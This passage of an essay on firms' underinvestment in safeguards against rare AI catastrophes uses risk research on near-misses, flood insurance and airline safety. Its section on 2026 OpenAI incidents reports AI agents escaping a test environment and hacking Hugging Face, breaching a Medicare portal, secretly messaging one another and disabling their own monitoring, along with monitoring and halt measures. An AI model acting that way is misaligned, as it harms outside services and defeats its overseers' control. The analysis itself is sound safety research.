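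Executives at large companies describe some of the same habits. In *Mastering Catastrophic Risk*, Kunreuther and Useem (2018) drew on interviews with directors, executives and managers at more than 100 large American companies in the S&P 500, and found that decision makers tend to be shortsighted about protection against catastrophes. Some saw a disaster as so unlikely that it fell below their threshold of concern, and many firms resisted paying up front for measures with no quick return.

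Kunreuther and Useem also found that the attacks of 2001, Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the financial crisis of 2008 and the Japanese earthquake of 2011 led many large companies to assess hazards more seriously and build stronger systems for managing them. Kunreuther and Useem rightly present this as good news, but each improvement followed a catastrophe. They also advise companies to restate yearly risks as risks over 30 years, which executives would not need to do if they already treated small probabilities correctly.

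The interviews cannot show how common the problem is, because Kunreuther and Useem don't report in their summary how many companies ignored each risk. The leaders they interviewed had all faced crises already, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Mastering Catastrophic Risk* (2018). People who have been through a crisis may exaggerate how blind they were before it. They may also take rare risks more seriously than executives who have never faced a crisis, and the managers of a young AI company are more like those executives.

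Kunreuther and Useem's team also studied falls in share prices of at least 20 percentage points relative to the company's industry within ten trading days. The most common causes were damage to reputation and marketing, failures in operations, and acquisitions. Information technology companies took an average of 132 weeks to recover. Ordinary property insurance would not cover most of that damage, which gives a large company another reason to spend on safeguards.

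### A simulation with language models as the managers

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies AI insurance directly, but in a simulation of 300 firms over 300 days. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, took the place of human managers and made each firm's decisions about adopting AI and seeking insurance. When insurance was available, 84% of firms were using AI at the end, compared with 75% without it, and an average of 1.3 firms went bankrupt instead of 4.3. About 97% of the firms using AI were insured.

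Such high take-up is weak evidence about real managers, because the researchers wrote much of the behavior into the program. The language model scored how much each firm wanted insurance, and the firm looked for a policy if its score reached 0.39, or 0.30 if it had been insured before. A fixed formula then chose among the quotes. Another formula halved each firm's memory of losses about every 16 days unless new losses occurred. We therefore cannot learn from the simulation whether real managers have a cutoff or how quickly they forget losses.

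The simulated losses also recurred throughout the simulation, unlike the rare failures at issue here. They came from AI agents failing at office tasks such as cleaning up files, drafting emails and updating records. Every firm could see recent claims and what its neighbors had done. Yuan and colleagues ran each version only three times, with the same model playing every firm and its reasoning mode switched off. Their results are useful for exploring how insurance might affect AI adoption under stated assumptions, but they are weak evidence about what a board does when nothing has gone wrong yet.

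### The records that would decide it

The most useful data would be the quotes for AI cover that insurers and brokers have given developers and deployers, both accepted and declined, with the price, limit and exclusions of each. Researchers would also need each firm's estimate of the chance and size of the loss from before it saw the quote, because a later estimate might only repeat the insurer's. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues wanted better data on companies' cash, short-term credit and managers' incentives, and those data would matter here too.

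If large firms are sensible to decline insurance, most refusals should come from companies that could easily absorb the loss, and startups that couldn't absorb it should accept fair offers. If both refuse at the same rate, even when the price is close to the expected loss, neglect of the risk becomes a more likely explanation.

Spending on safeguards would be a stronger test, because a large firm has no good financial reason to skip one that saves it more than it costs. Researchers could ask developers and deployers which safeguards they had considered and rejected, and what the cost and estimated benefit of each were. They should count only losses the firm itself would bear. A rejected monitor like the bank's would count against the large-firm view. If the monitor never appeared on the list, minutes of board and risk meetings might show whether anyone had raised the danger.

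These records would need to start before the first AI catastrophe, because afterwards careful and careless firms may both be buying protection, as they were when Marsh & McLennan's brokers filled in their forms in 2007.

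## Whether near-misses make organizations more or less careful

A firm that has never had an AI disaster may still have had a near-miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but by chance did not. Suppose the bank's AI agents start sending customers' money to the wrong accounts on a public holiday, when the payment network is closed, and staff cancel the transfers the next morning. Nobody loses anything, but on a working day the bank might have lost $500 million.

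Research on risk supports two opposite predictions about what the bank's managers will do next. The availability heuristic should make them more careful, because they now have a vivid example to recall, like the managers who built up cash after a nearby hurricane. But people also learn from outcomes, and since the bank ran its agents without the $200,000 monitor and came to no harm, its managers may conclude that they never needed it.

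The reaction seems to depend on how people interpret the event. Robin Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls a near-miss "resilient" if people take it as a sign that they can withstand the hazard, and "vulnerable" if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The bank's managers could truthfully tell their board either that staff caught every transfer or that only the holiday saved the bank.

### What a near-miss should teach

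Managers are sometimes right to relax after a near-miss. A disaster at the bank happens only if the agents go wrong across many accounts and nobody stops the transfers in time. If the yearly chance that the agents go wrong is 1 in 50, and the chance that nobody then stops the transfers is 1 in 20, the yearly chance of disaster is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000.

The right lesson depends on how firmly the bank knows these two numbers. Suppose its estimate of a is only as reliable as a record of one failure in 50 years, and its estimate of b only as reliable as a record of 20 failures, one of which nobody caught. The near-miss adds a year with a failure to the first record and a caught failure to the second:

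a × b = (2/51) × (1/21) ≈ 1 in 536

The estimated risk almost doubles because the rescue was expected but the agents' failure was a surprise. The monitor's value under the expected-loss benchmark rises from $250,000 to about $467,000 a year.

| What the bank has just seen | Estimated yearly chance of disaster | Yearly value of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 in 1,000 | $250,000 |
| A quiet year | 1 in 1,020 | $245,000 |
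| A near-miss, with a and b both uncertain | 1 in 536 | $467,000 |
| A near-miss, with a already known exactly | 1 in 1,050 | $238,000 |

A bank with a long record of how often its agents go wrong learns from a near-miss only that staff caught one more failure, so it can reasonably feel a little safer. Few firms have run AI agents long enough to have such a record. The bank should also ask why staff caught the failure. If they caught it only because of the holiday, the near-miss is no evidence that they would catch the next one, and the estimate should rise to 1 in 510.

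Someone who already knows the odds should learn nothing from a near-miss. Researchers can therefore test in the laboratory whether people misread near-misses, by giving them the odds and seeing whether a story about a lucky escape still changes what they do.

### Rovers, floods and evacuations

Dillon and her Georgetown University colleague Catherine Tinsley ran many of these tests. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

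If only luck separates a near-miss from a failure, the manager deserves much the same rating for both. But an organization that judges its managers by results gives them little reason to investigate a near-miss and some reason to keep quiet about it. This adds to the bank manager's existing incentive to skip the monitor.

In a second set of experiments, students played a computer game in which they directed a rover's daily operations and could look up estimates of damage to its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave every player the same data on failures, but those who also received a final paragraph describing earlier near-misses chose riskier options.

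Players who had read about near-misses felt the situation was less dangerous, which seems to explain the result, but they did not necessarily think a failure had become less likely. Managers who must record a probability for each risk could therefore leave the figure in the firm's register at 1 in 1,000 while becoming unwilling to pay for a monitor.

*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) attributes the riskier choices to base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too much weight to the case at hand and too little to how often such events generally happen. This explanation is compatible with the first, since a manager who remembers how the last near-miss ended may both feel safer and ignore the statistics.

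*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports that people who had information about an earlier near-miss were less likely to buy flood insurance than people who had none. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* adds that some people with the information chose no insurance at all. The researchers found the same pattern among members of the public and among people with a professional interest in risk and natural disasters.

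The second study tested whether people would evacuate before a hurricane at different stated probabilities of damage. Near-miss information still had a strong effect, even though participants knew the stated odds and so had little reason to treat someone's earlier good luck as evidence about the risk. A participant who distrusted those odds might still have treated it as evidence.

These results count against the simplest version of the availability heuristic. Reading about a hurricane that almost struck made people less inclined to protect themselves, even though it should have made hurricanes easier to imagine. An example that comes easily to mind may not frighten people if it ended well.

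### Changing the description

How people interpret a near-miss can change how they react to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people made riskier choices when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, but favored more precautions when they recognized it as a disaster that almost happened. This pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with varying amounts of expertise.

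The oil-drilling scenario most resembles the decisions an AI developer makes. The person at the firm who writes up what happened may also have approved the system. A reassuring report could therefore reduce spending on safeguards even if it is true and hides nothing.

It is less clear that an alarming description makes people more careful than they would have been with no near-miss. In the first experiment of *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who read about a harmless near-miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who read nothing about the past or people who read about a near-miss with obvious signs of harm. This shows that signs of harm removed the false reassurance, but not that they made people more cautious than those who read nothing about the past.

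The 2015 study also tested whether appetite for risk or optimism explained the difference. Participants' general appetite for risk was the same whichever story they read, but those who read about a harmless escape felt more optimistic in general, which helped to explain why they took fewer precautions.

Organizations differ from these participants because people inside them argue about what an event meant. Dillon regards it as an open question which interpretation a group adopts when some members have had a resilient near-miss and others a vulnerable one. The leaders' attitude probably matters. Peter Madsen, a management professor, found that NASA was better at recognizing near-misses when its leaders emphasized safety and the significance of the project, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. But leaders may emphasize safety most just after an accident,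 when everyone is already looking for warning signs, so their emphasis may explain only part of the improvement.

### A hurricane that turned away

Hypothetical choices may not predict what people do in a real emergency, and the evidence from real hurricanes that near-misses make people less careful is weaker. In 1996, Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied how South Carolinians responded to Hurricane Fran later that year. According to Dillon, they found no evidence that people had stopped heeding warnings, and the unnecessary evacuations for Bertha played only a minor part in decisions about Fran.

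The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake seems to have reassured some residents near San Francisco. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes earlier research on aftershock warnings there. People who had come through the first earthquake without much damage tended to expect little harm from later ones. Some may have been right, since a house that survives a strong earthquake undamaged could be on firmer ground than its neighbors.

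For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (2024), De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida by telephone between August 29 and September 2, 2019, while forecasters still thought the storm might strike the state. Dorian never made landfall in Florida, and the researchers surveyed 255 of the same households again several months later.

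Average worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4 (p = 0.017). People's concern about the consequences of a flood and their estimates of its probability and damage also fell, but these declines were not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that a near-miss changes people's feelings more than their estimates. The researchers tested four measures of perceived risk, and the fall in worry would not be significant after a standard correction for four tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. They also had no measurement from before the storm. People worry more while a hurricane is approaching, so worry may only have returned to its usual level afterward. A near-miss effect would require people to end up less worried than they were before Dorian formed.

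The survey also conflicts with the experiments on whether people's attitudes to risk change. In the survey, average risk aversion fell from 3.9 during the threat to 2.8 afterwards on an 11-point scale, whereas appetite for risk stayed stable in the experiment on optimism. An emergency probably makes people cautious for a while in a way that a written scenario cannot.

People whose homes had flooded before were more worried and concerned about flooding, and more likely to give it a high probability. De Wolf and colleagues conclude that being flooded affects availability, or how easily a flood comes to mind, more than being in a situation where flooding is on everyone's mind. If the same is true of AI, a near-miss may be much less memorable than a disaster.

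### What airlines learned

Airlines are a better comparison for AI companies, because they are organizations and have detailed records of things going wrong. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Its regressions compared each airline with its own record at other times, so permanent differences between airlines could not explain the results.

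Airlines improved after accidents, including those at other airlines, and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near-misses without clear warning of serious danger.

In the McDonough School of Business' *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Madsen gives two conditions for learning from a near-miss. It has to belong to a recognized category, and people have to know that this category has caused accidents before. A near-miss for an unprecedented AI failure cannot meet the second condition. If AI companies learn as airlines do, they will tend to overlook the near-misses that could have warned them of such failures.

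The crash of Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 in March 2000 shows how a risky practice can come to seem normal. The pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway in Burbank, California. That kind of landing had worked before, but this time the aircraft went through a metal blast fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. Investigators thought the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway. A firm that gives AI agents a little more freedom after each uneventful month could make a similar mistake.

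Even good data on near-misses can be hard to interpret. During one month, surveillance equipment at four American airports recorded no taxiway collisions between aircraft, but it recorded times when two aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Near-collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near-collisions per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
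| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

The researchers ask whether Atlanta is more dangerous than Minneapolis-St. Paul or just more skilled at keeping aircraft close together. According to the business school's article, near-collisions were 31% more common at Atlanta, but the counts it gives imply a rate about 11% lower. Memphis has by far the highest rate, though with only five events, that could be partly bad luck. A company that counts its AI agents' near-misses would also have trouble interpreting the count, because a higher one might mean worse agents, heavier use or a better detector.

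### OpenAI's incidents and pauses in 2026

OpenAI's response to several publicly known incidents in 2026 is one example of how a developer reacts to a scare. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused some aspects of AI training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The company had never before paused any development over safety. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, stayed on hold, while smaller runs and work on customer products continued.

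OpenAI also announced safeguards that would remain after the pause. It isolated its test environments more thoroughly and expanded its monitoring, which had covered only the "highest risk workloads". For months before the hack, its agents had left one another notes on a message board, apparently without any employee knowing. The new monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot dismiss the alert as a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they must pause the run. OpenAI estimated that the safeguards would increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%.

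This looks like a vulnerable near-miss, in which an organization sees how much worse an event could have been and acts to prevent a repeat. But OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had underlined the urgency. OpenAI had also given its highest cybersecurity risk rating to Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the hack, and its policy committed it to pausing development when a model received that rating. Either the hack or the rating might have been enough to cause the pause, so nobody outside the company can say how much the near-miss contributed.

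The hack also harmed other companies. It was a near-miss only compared with some larger disaster, and an event with identifiable victims is hard to describe as a success. Given the airline results, we would expect a strong reaction.

An earlier incident attracted much less attention at first. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November article in Information Age. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but still called the incident "completely unacceptable", a judgment that was not based on the outcome alone.

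OpenAI announced no pause until after the July hack. It may have known about the breach and thought little of it, or it may not have noticed it yet. A company needs a different way of judging near-misses if it dismisses them, and better monitoring if it fails to notice them.

The next pause is more revealing because a much smaller event prompted it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Managers who judged only by results would have had little reason to stop. But the July escape had already shown what a model with unauthorized access could do, so OpenAI knew this kind of event was dangerous. Both of Madsen's conditions for learning were met.

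OpenAI again kept some of the measures after the pause ended. In October it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) describes this as a response to a series of incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is a useful improvement, but the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice the problem, which could be much longer.

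OpenAI has also published accounts of its agents' misbehavior. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* counted 19 cases by October 16, most from May or June. Four days later, OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The word "benign" encourages readers to see the incidents as signs of resilience, but the admission that the cause is unknown discourages that reading.

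Publishing such cases lets other developers learn from them, as airlines learn from one another's accidents. But OpenAI chooses how to describe them, and the experiments suggest that wording matters. As of August 18, it had not released a full technical account of the Hugging Face hack, and outsiders could not judge whether the new safeguards were adequate.

### A delay that no incident prompted

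Anthropic's delay of its next training run is a useful comparison because the company denies that a near-miss caused it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Dario Amodei announced the delay on November 30, in an essay that followed up his September call to slow AI development. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

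*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says the delay is mainly to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). He writes that Anthropic acted "proactively", not in response to an incident or a credible concern about one. He also calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

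If Amodei's account is complete, a developer can spend heavily on safety without a scare of its own, which would count against the view that companies act only after something goes wrong. But Anthropic had just watched OpenAI, a competitor, go through several incidents, and airlines improve after other airlines' accidents. Amodei's statement rules out an incident as the cause of the delay, but OpenAI's troubles could still have had a more general influence on how Anthropic thought about risk.

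Anthropic took a more reassuring public position in August, arguing that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By pointing to its own safeguards, Anthropic gave its rival's near-miss a resilient reading, although its claim may have been accurate. Three months later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time of its decision. The two positions can be consistent, since the later one was about a new generation of models.

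The delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). One reason the effect might be so small is that smaller-scale research continues while a single large run is stopped.

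The estimate measures only delay, but Amodei's stated aims were security and alignment. If the extra weeks prevent someone from stealing the model, they could be far more valuable than a three-day delay. The length of a pause is a poor measure of how much protection a company has gained. Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

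### The near-misses that nobody reports

OpenAI's behavior fits the airline findings, but the incidents that became public are a biased sample. News organizations report on hacked companies and breached government portals, and seldom hear about an agent that almost did something terrible but failed by chance. The public cases are therefore mostly obvious ones, which organizations tend to learn from, and researchers could study all of them without finding a resilient near-miss.

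AI incident databases do little to correct this. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that they rely mainly on media reports and lack specialist teams like those that investigate aviation accidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that collecting information about incidents does not reduce risk by itself, because someone also has to work out what caused them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that deployers set up simple channels for reporting near-misses, protect people who raise concerns, and follow a set routine for turning reports into new tests and policies.

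With such reports from many firms, researchers could repeat the airline study for AI by comparing each firm's spending on safeguards before and after a near-miss, and checking whether spending rose only when the danger was obvious. For now, the evidence covers two large developers over about five months. Both had other reasons to act, including competition, public criticism and their own written policies. Neither has published the risk estimates needed to judge whether it now spends enough by the expected-loss benchmark.

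We can infer even less from the evidence about how deployers would respond. If the bank's agents went wrong on a public holiday and staff cancelled the transfers, the bank would probably have no victims to compensate or reporters to answer. Its managers could then buy the monitor, or they could record that the existing controls had worked and decide not to buy it.

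## Whether protection fades after quiet years

Suppose the near-miss persuades the bank to buy the $200,000 monitor. The managers then have to approve the cost again every year, and each quiet year gives them another reason to question it. Homeowners make a similar choice whenever a flood policy comes up for renewal, and economists have decades of records of those choices.

### Flood insurance before and after a flood

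Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance in communities across the United States from 1990 to 2007. In that time, presidents declared 643 flood disasters, and 92% of the counties studied had at least one.

The federal government sets premiums by type of flood zone for the whole country, so a flood does not make its victims' insurance more expensive. Between 1996 and 2005, average rates rose by only about 0.6% a year after inflation for newer buildings and 1.5% for older ones. A change in price therefore cannot explain a jump in purchases after a flood, which probably happens because people have changed their minds about the risk.

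Gallagher compared the number of policies per person in each flooded community with the number in the year before the flood, controlling for lasting differences between communities and for anything that affected a whole state in a given year. Policies per person were flat in the years before a flood, then 8% above the pre-flood level in the flood year and 9% above it the year after, which was the peak. A town with 100 policies before the flood would therefore gain about nine. The increase then shrank steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect.

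When a second flood hit the same community, the rise and decline happened again. Floods that caused little damage had about the same effect as costly ones, so people did not seem to be learning how much damage a flood can do.

People also reacted to floods they had only seen on television. In unflooded communities that shared a television market with a flooded one, take-up rose by about a third as much as in the flooded one, and the effect lasted six years. Local stations in markets with a flood disaster broadcast more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. Viewers far from the flood reacted as strongly as viewers close to it. They reacted no more strongly when the flooded county had a flood history similar to their own, although such a flood should have been better evidence of their own risk.

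It is less clear whether people have too little insurance before a flood or too much after it. Most homeowners pay premiums 30% to 40% higher than their expected damage. Judged by expected loss alone, they should never buy, so the surge in purchases after a flood is a mistake. A risk-averse owner may be right to buy at that price, but then should have bought before the flood and kept the policy afterwards.

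### Forgetting, moving away and the evening news

A rise in take-up after a flood can be reasonable, because a flood is evidence about the risk. The decline during later quiet years is harder to justify. Imagine two similar towns, each with one flood in a 100-year record. The next year a flood hits one of them, so its residents should now estimate the yearly chance at 2 in 101, and residents of the other town at 1 in 101. After nine more years without a flood in either town, the estimates should be 2 in 110 and 1 in 110, both slightly lower than before, but the first still double the second.

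Gallagher's method compares flooded communities with others in the same state and year. If people remembered everything, the gap between them should close very slowly, as later floods made the extra one less important. In Gallagher's alternative model, people give each year only a fraction, δ, of the weight they give the year after it. The table shows what happens in the two towns if δ is 0.8 and only their starting estimate keeps its full weight over time.

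| Quiet years since the flood | Flooded town's estimate as a multiple of the other town's, with full memory | The same, with δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.51 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 1.13 |

Gallagher used flood records going back to 1958 to simulate people who remember all past floods and people who give older floods less weight. Full memory could not explain both how much insurance take-up jumped after a flood and how fast it then declined. The versions that fitted best always gave older floods less weight. In a longer set of county data, take-up returned to its old level after about 15 years. With full memory, the return would have taken about 15 years longer, according to the American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016* (2016).

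A town's memory of a flood can also fade through turnover, even if no resident forgets it. If a fifth of the residents left every year and people who knew nothing about the flood replaced them, the town's average estimate would follow the right-hand column of the table exactly. Forgetting is therefore hard to distinguish from migration in data on whole communities.

Real migration is slower, with newcomers making up an average of about 5.5% of a county's population each year. At that rate, 60% of the people who saw a flood would still live there nine years later. But Gallagher also tried a model in which residents remember perfectly and count only the years since they arrived, and many versions of it fitted the data. The direct evidence on migration is mixed. Insurance take-up fell faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, but counties with high migration did not differ significantly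 from counties with low migration.

Migration cannot easily explain changes in cover among owners who renew their policies, because they have usually not moved. Melancon's *Study of insurance demand finds errant behavior after disasters* describes research by David Eckles and colleagues on about a million Florida property policies from 2002 to 2008. Owners with larger losses chose lower deductibles (the part of a loss that the owner pays) at the next renewal, and owners bought less cover as years passed without a loss.

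Availability fits all of these findings. It fits the television result best, because a flood on the evening news comes easily to mind whether or not it is evidence of risk to the viewer's own house. Gallagher does not choose between availability and the learning models. The length of time involved may also matter. In a London School of Economics article (2014), Gallagher contrasts floods with a cluster of cancer cases that lowered local house prices. Homeowners there seemed to use all the evidence, but every case had occurred within three years.

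### Policies that people had to keep

Some of the decline occurs because insurance requirements end, not because memories fade. Homeowners who accept certain federal disaster grants must carry flood insurance afterwards, and many drop it when the obligation ends. *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities* (Kousky, 2017) covers the Atlantic and Gulf coasts from 2001 to 2010. A hurricane raised flood insurance purchases by 7.2% the next year, and the effect disappeared within three years. After Kousky accounted for the policies that aid rules required, the rise was only 1.5%.

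That seriously challenges the usual reading of the flood data, but it does not account for the television effect, because residents of unflooded counties received no disaster grants and so nobody required them to buy insurance.

In *Learning from experience*, Petkov and Ortega (2025) found both fading and lasting protection in New York after Hurricane Sandy in October 2012. The details here come from an earlier version of the study, *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (2024). Inside the official high-risk zone, where Sandy flooded 87% of buildings, insurance take-up surged and then fell back within about three years. Between 50% and 70% of the extra policies were a special type that aid recipients had to hold for three years. When those policies expired, staying insured cost substantially more, and most owners dropped their coverage. Because their price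 rose, their decision to leave is poor evidence that they had forgotten the storm.

Homeowners within 250 meters of the zone behaved very differently. No law required them to insure, and before Sandy they held about 26 policies for every 100 buildings. Sandy flooded about a third of the buildings there, many perhaps for the first time. Take-up rose by 17 percentage points in 2013 and was still about that high in 2021, when the data end. Petkov and Ortega think the flood permanently raised these residents' estimates of the risk. Being able to buy a policy for around $400 a year also helped.

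Evidence from one storm in one city is not enough to conclude that first-time victims usually keep their insurance. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2023) estimates that, in places across the country where flood insurance is voluntary, a flood disaster raised take-up by 7% the following year and the effect was gone after five years. Voluntary protection therefore does seem to fade in general, and aid rules do not fully explain why.

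People who have not been through a disaster also drop flood insurance. Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, followed the 841,000 policies that were new in 2001. Of these, 73% were still in force after one year, 49% after two years and 20% after eight. Half of all Americans had lived in their homes for at least five or six years, so moving explains only part of this decline.

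After Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, people bought 1.3 million new flood insurance policies in 2006. Three years later, 48% of them were still in force. For policies bought in each of the previous five years, the three-year rate ranged from 39% to 57%, so people who bought after Katrina kept their policies about as long as earlier buyers did. Much of the turnover seems to come from an ordinary habit of not renewing, which is one reason these researchers favor policies that last several years.

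Homeowners who made a small claim in their first year kept their flood insurance longer than those with no claim, perhaps because it had already proved a good investment. Those with very large claims dropped it sooner. Some had probably lost their homes, and others may have believed that a second flood could not follow so soon. A firm whose AI policy regularly paid for small mistakes might also renew it because it had proved a good investment, without thinking about catastrophes.

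### How much relaxing is reasonable

A firm that lowers its estimate after a quiet year is not necessarily forgetting anything. Under the same full-memory rule that Gallagher tested, a person's initial belief works like a record of *a* bad years and *b* quiet ones, which makes the estimated yearly chance a/(a + b). After n more quiet years the estimate is

a / (a + b + n)

Someone who starts with weights of 1 and 99 thinks the yearly chance of a failure is 1%. Ten quiet years lower that estimate only to 1/110, or 0.91%. Someone who starts with weights of 1 and 9 thinks the chance is 10%, and ten quiet years halve it to 5%. The second person's estimate changes more because it initially rested on much less evidence. Nobody has long experience of AI agents, so some fading is reasonable.

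For the bank, the answer depends on how much evidence supports its estimate of 1 in 1,000. By the expected-loss benchmark, the monitor is worth its price as long as the chance is at least 1 in 1,250.

| Years of evidence behind the first estimate (a + b) | Estimate after ten quiet years | Quiet years needed to reach 1 in 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,100 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,010 | 250 |

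The bank could reasonably cancel the monitor after three quiet years if the first estimate was little more than a guess, but not if it rested on the equivalent of a century of evidence. Managers who want to save the money can always claim later that the estimate was a guess, so the bank should record at the outset how much weight it deserves.

These figures assume that the bank had no monitor during the quiet years. If it had a monitor that halved the risk, some of the quiet would be due to the monitor. Each quiet year would then provide only about half as much evidence about the unmonitored risk, and the waiting times in the last column would roughly double.

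### When each year brings a new model

The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. Gallagher assumes this about floods and gives some support for it. Officials had rarely redrawn the flood maps, and a statistical test showed no sign that a flood in one year changed the chance of a flood the next.

AI systems change too quickly for a long run of quiet years to justify a much lower estimate of risk. Suppose a year's record loses half its value as evidence with each year that passes. An endless run of quiet years would then add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or two years of evidence. Someone who started with an estimate of 10% could never justify one below 1/12, or about 8.3%.

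People in flood towns drop their insurance as they give less weight to the last flood. But an AI firm that has had no disaster has only quiet years behind it, so giving less weight to the past should lead it to keep its safeguards. The new model might be safer than the old one, but the old model's record is weak evidence either way.

When a supplier replaces a model, a firm should treat part of its safety record as out of date and review any safeguard it has cut. An insurer or a regulator could check whether it does. A firm that cancels a monitor because it has gone five years without an incident, but used five different models in that time, overstates its evidence, since much of that record comes from models it no longer uses.

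### Whether staff turnover makes firms forget

Firms lose employees who remember a near-miss, just as towns lose residents who remember a flood. If a fifth of the bank's staff left every year, only about half of those who saw the near-miss would remain after three years. But a new risk manager inherits the incident reports, the risk register and the contract for the monitor, while a family moving to a town that has flooded doesn't get the last owner's memories. Turnover among the few people who approve the budget probably matters more than turnover in general.

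Researchers have found that organizations relax after a failure. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), by Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler, argues that they swing between a focus on safety and a focus on other goals. The theory came from studying NASA, which lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

The University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* summarizes a study of 146 drug companies, 48 of which had a serious error between 1997 and 2004. An error could be the withdrawal of a drug for safety reasons, a regulator's refusal to approve one, or a new boxed warning on a label. After an error, companies applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials, but this caution declined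 over time.

Some of the decline could be sensible, because a company that knows why a drug failed no longer needs the extra tests. But the researchers also argue that the activities that replaced safety work led to later errors, which suggests that at least some companies cut safety work too much.

The University of Texas at Austin lists staff turnover, reorganization, new leaders, pressure from investors and complacency among the possible reasons a company's attention moves. In *Never Again… Until Next Time*, Polidoro calls complacency the most common. He says a long period without errors creates a false sense of security, and managers start to see old causes for concern as normal or improbable. This can happen even if no one leaves. Polidoro gives no figures for this ranking, and counts of patents and drug tests cannot show why a company's attention moved.

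Turnover among managers looks too slow to explain how quickly protection fades. The companies that built up cash after a nearby hurricane no longer held the extra after about two years. Even if a fifth of their managers left each year, 64% of those who remembered the storm would still have been there after two years. Researchers could test the role of turnover directly by comparing how long safeguards last at firms whose senior managers stayed after a failure and at firms whose senior managers left.

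In *Failing to Learn* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organizations that launch rockets, satellites and shuttles learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and lost the knowledge from failures more slowly. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai said that knowledge from success was "often fleeting", while knowledge from failure lasted for years.

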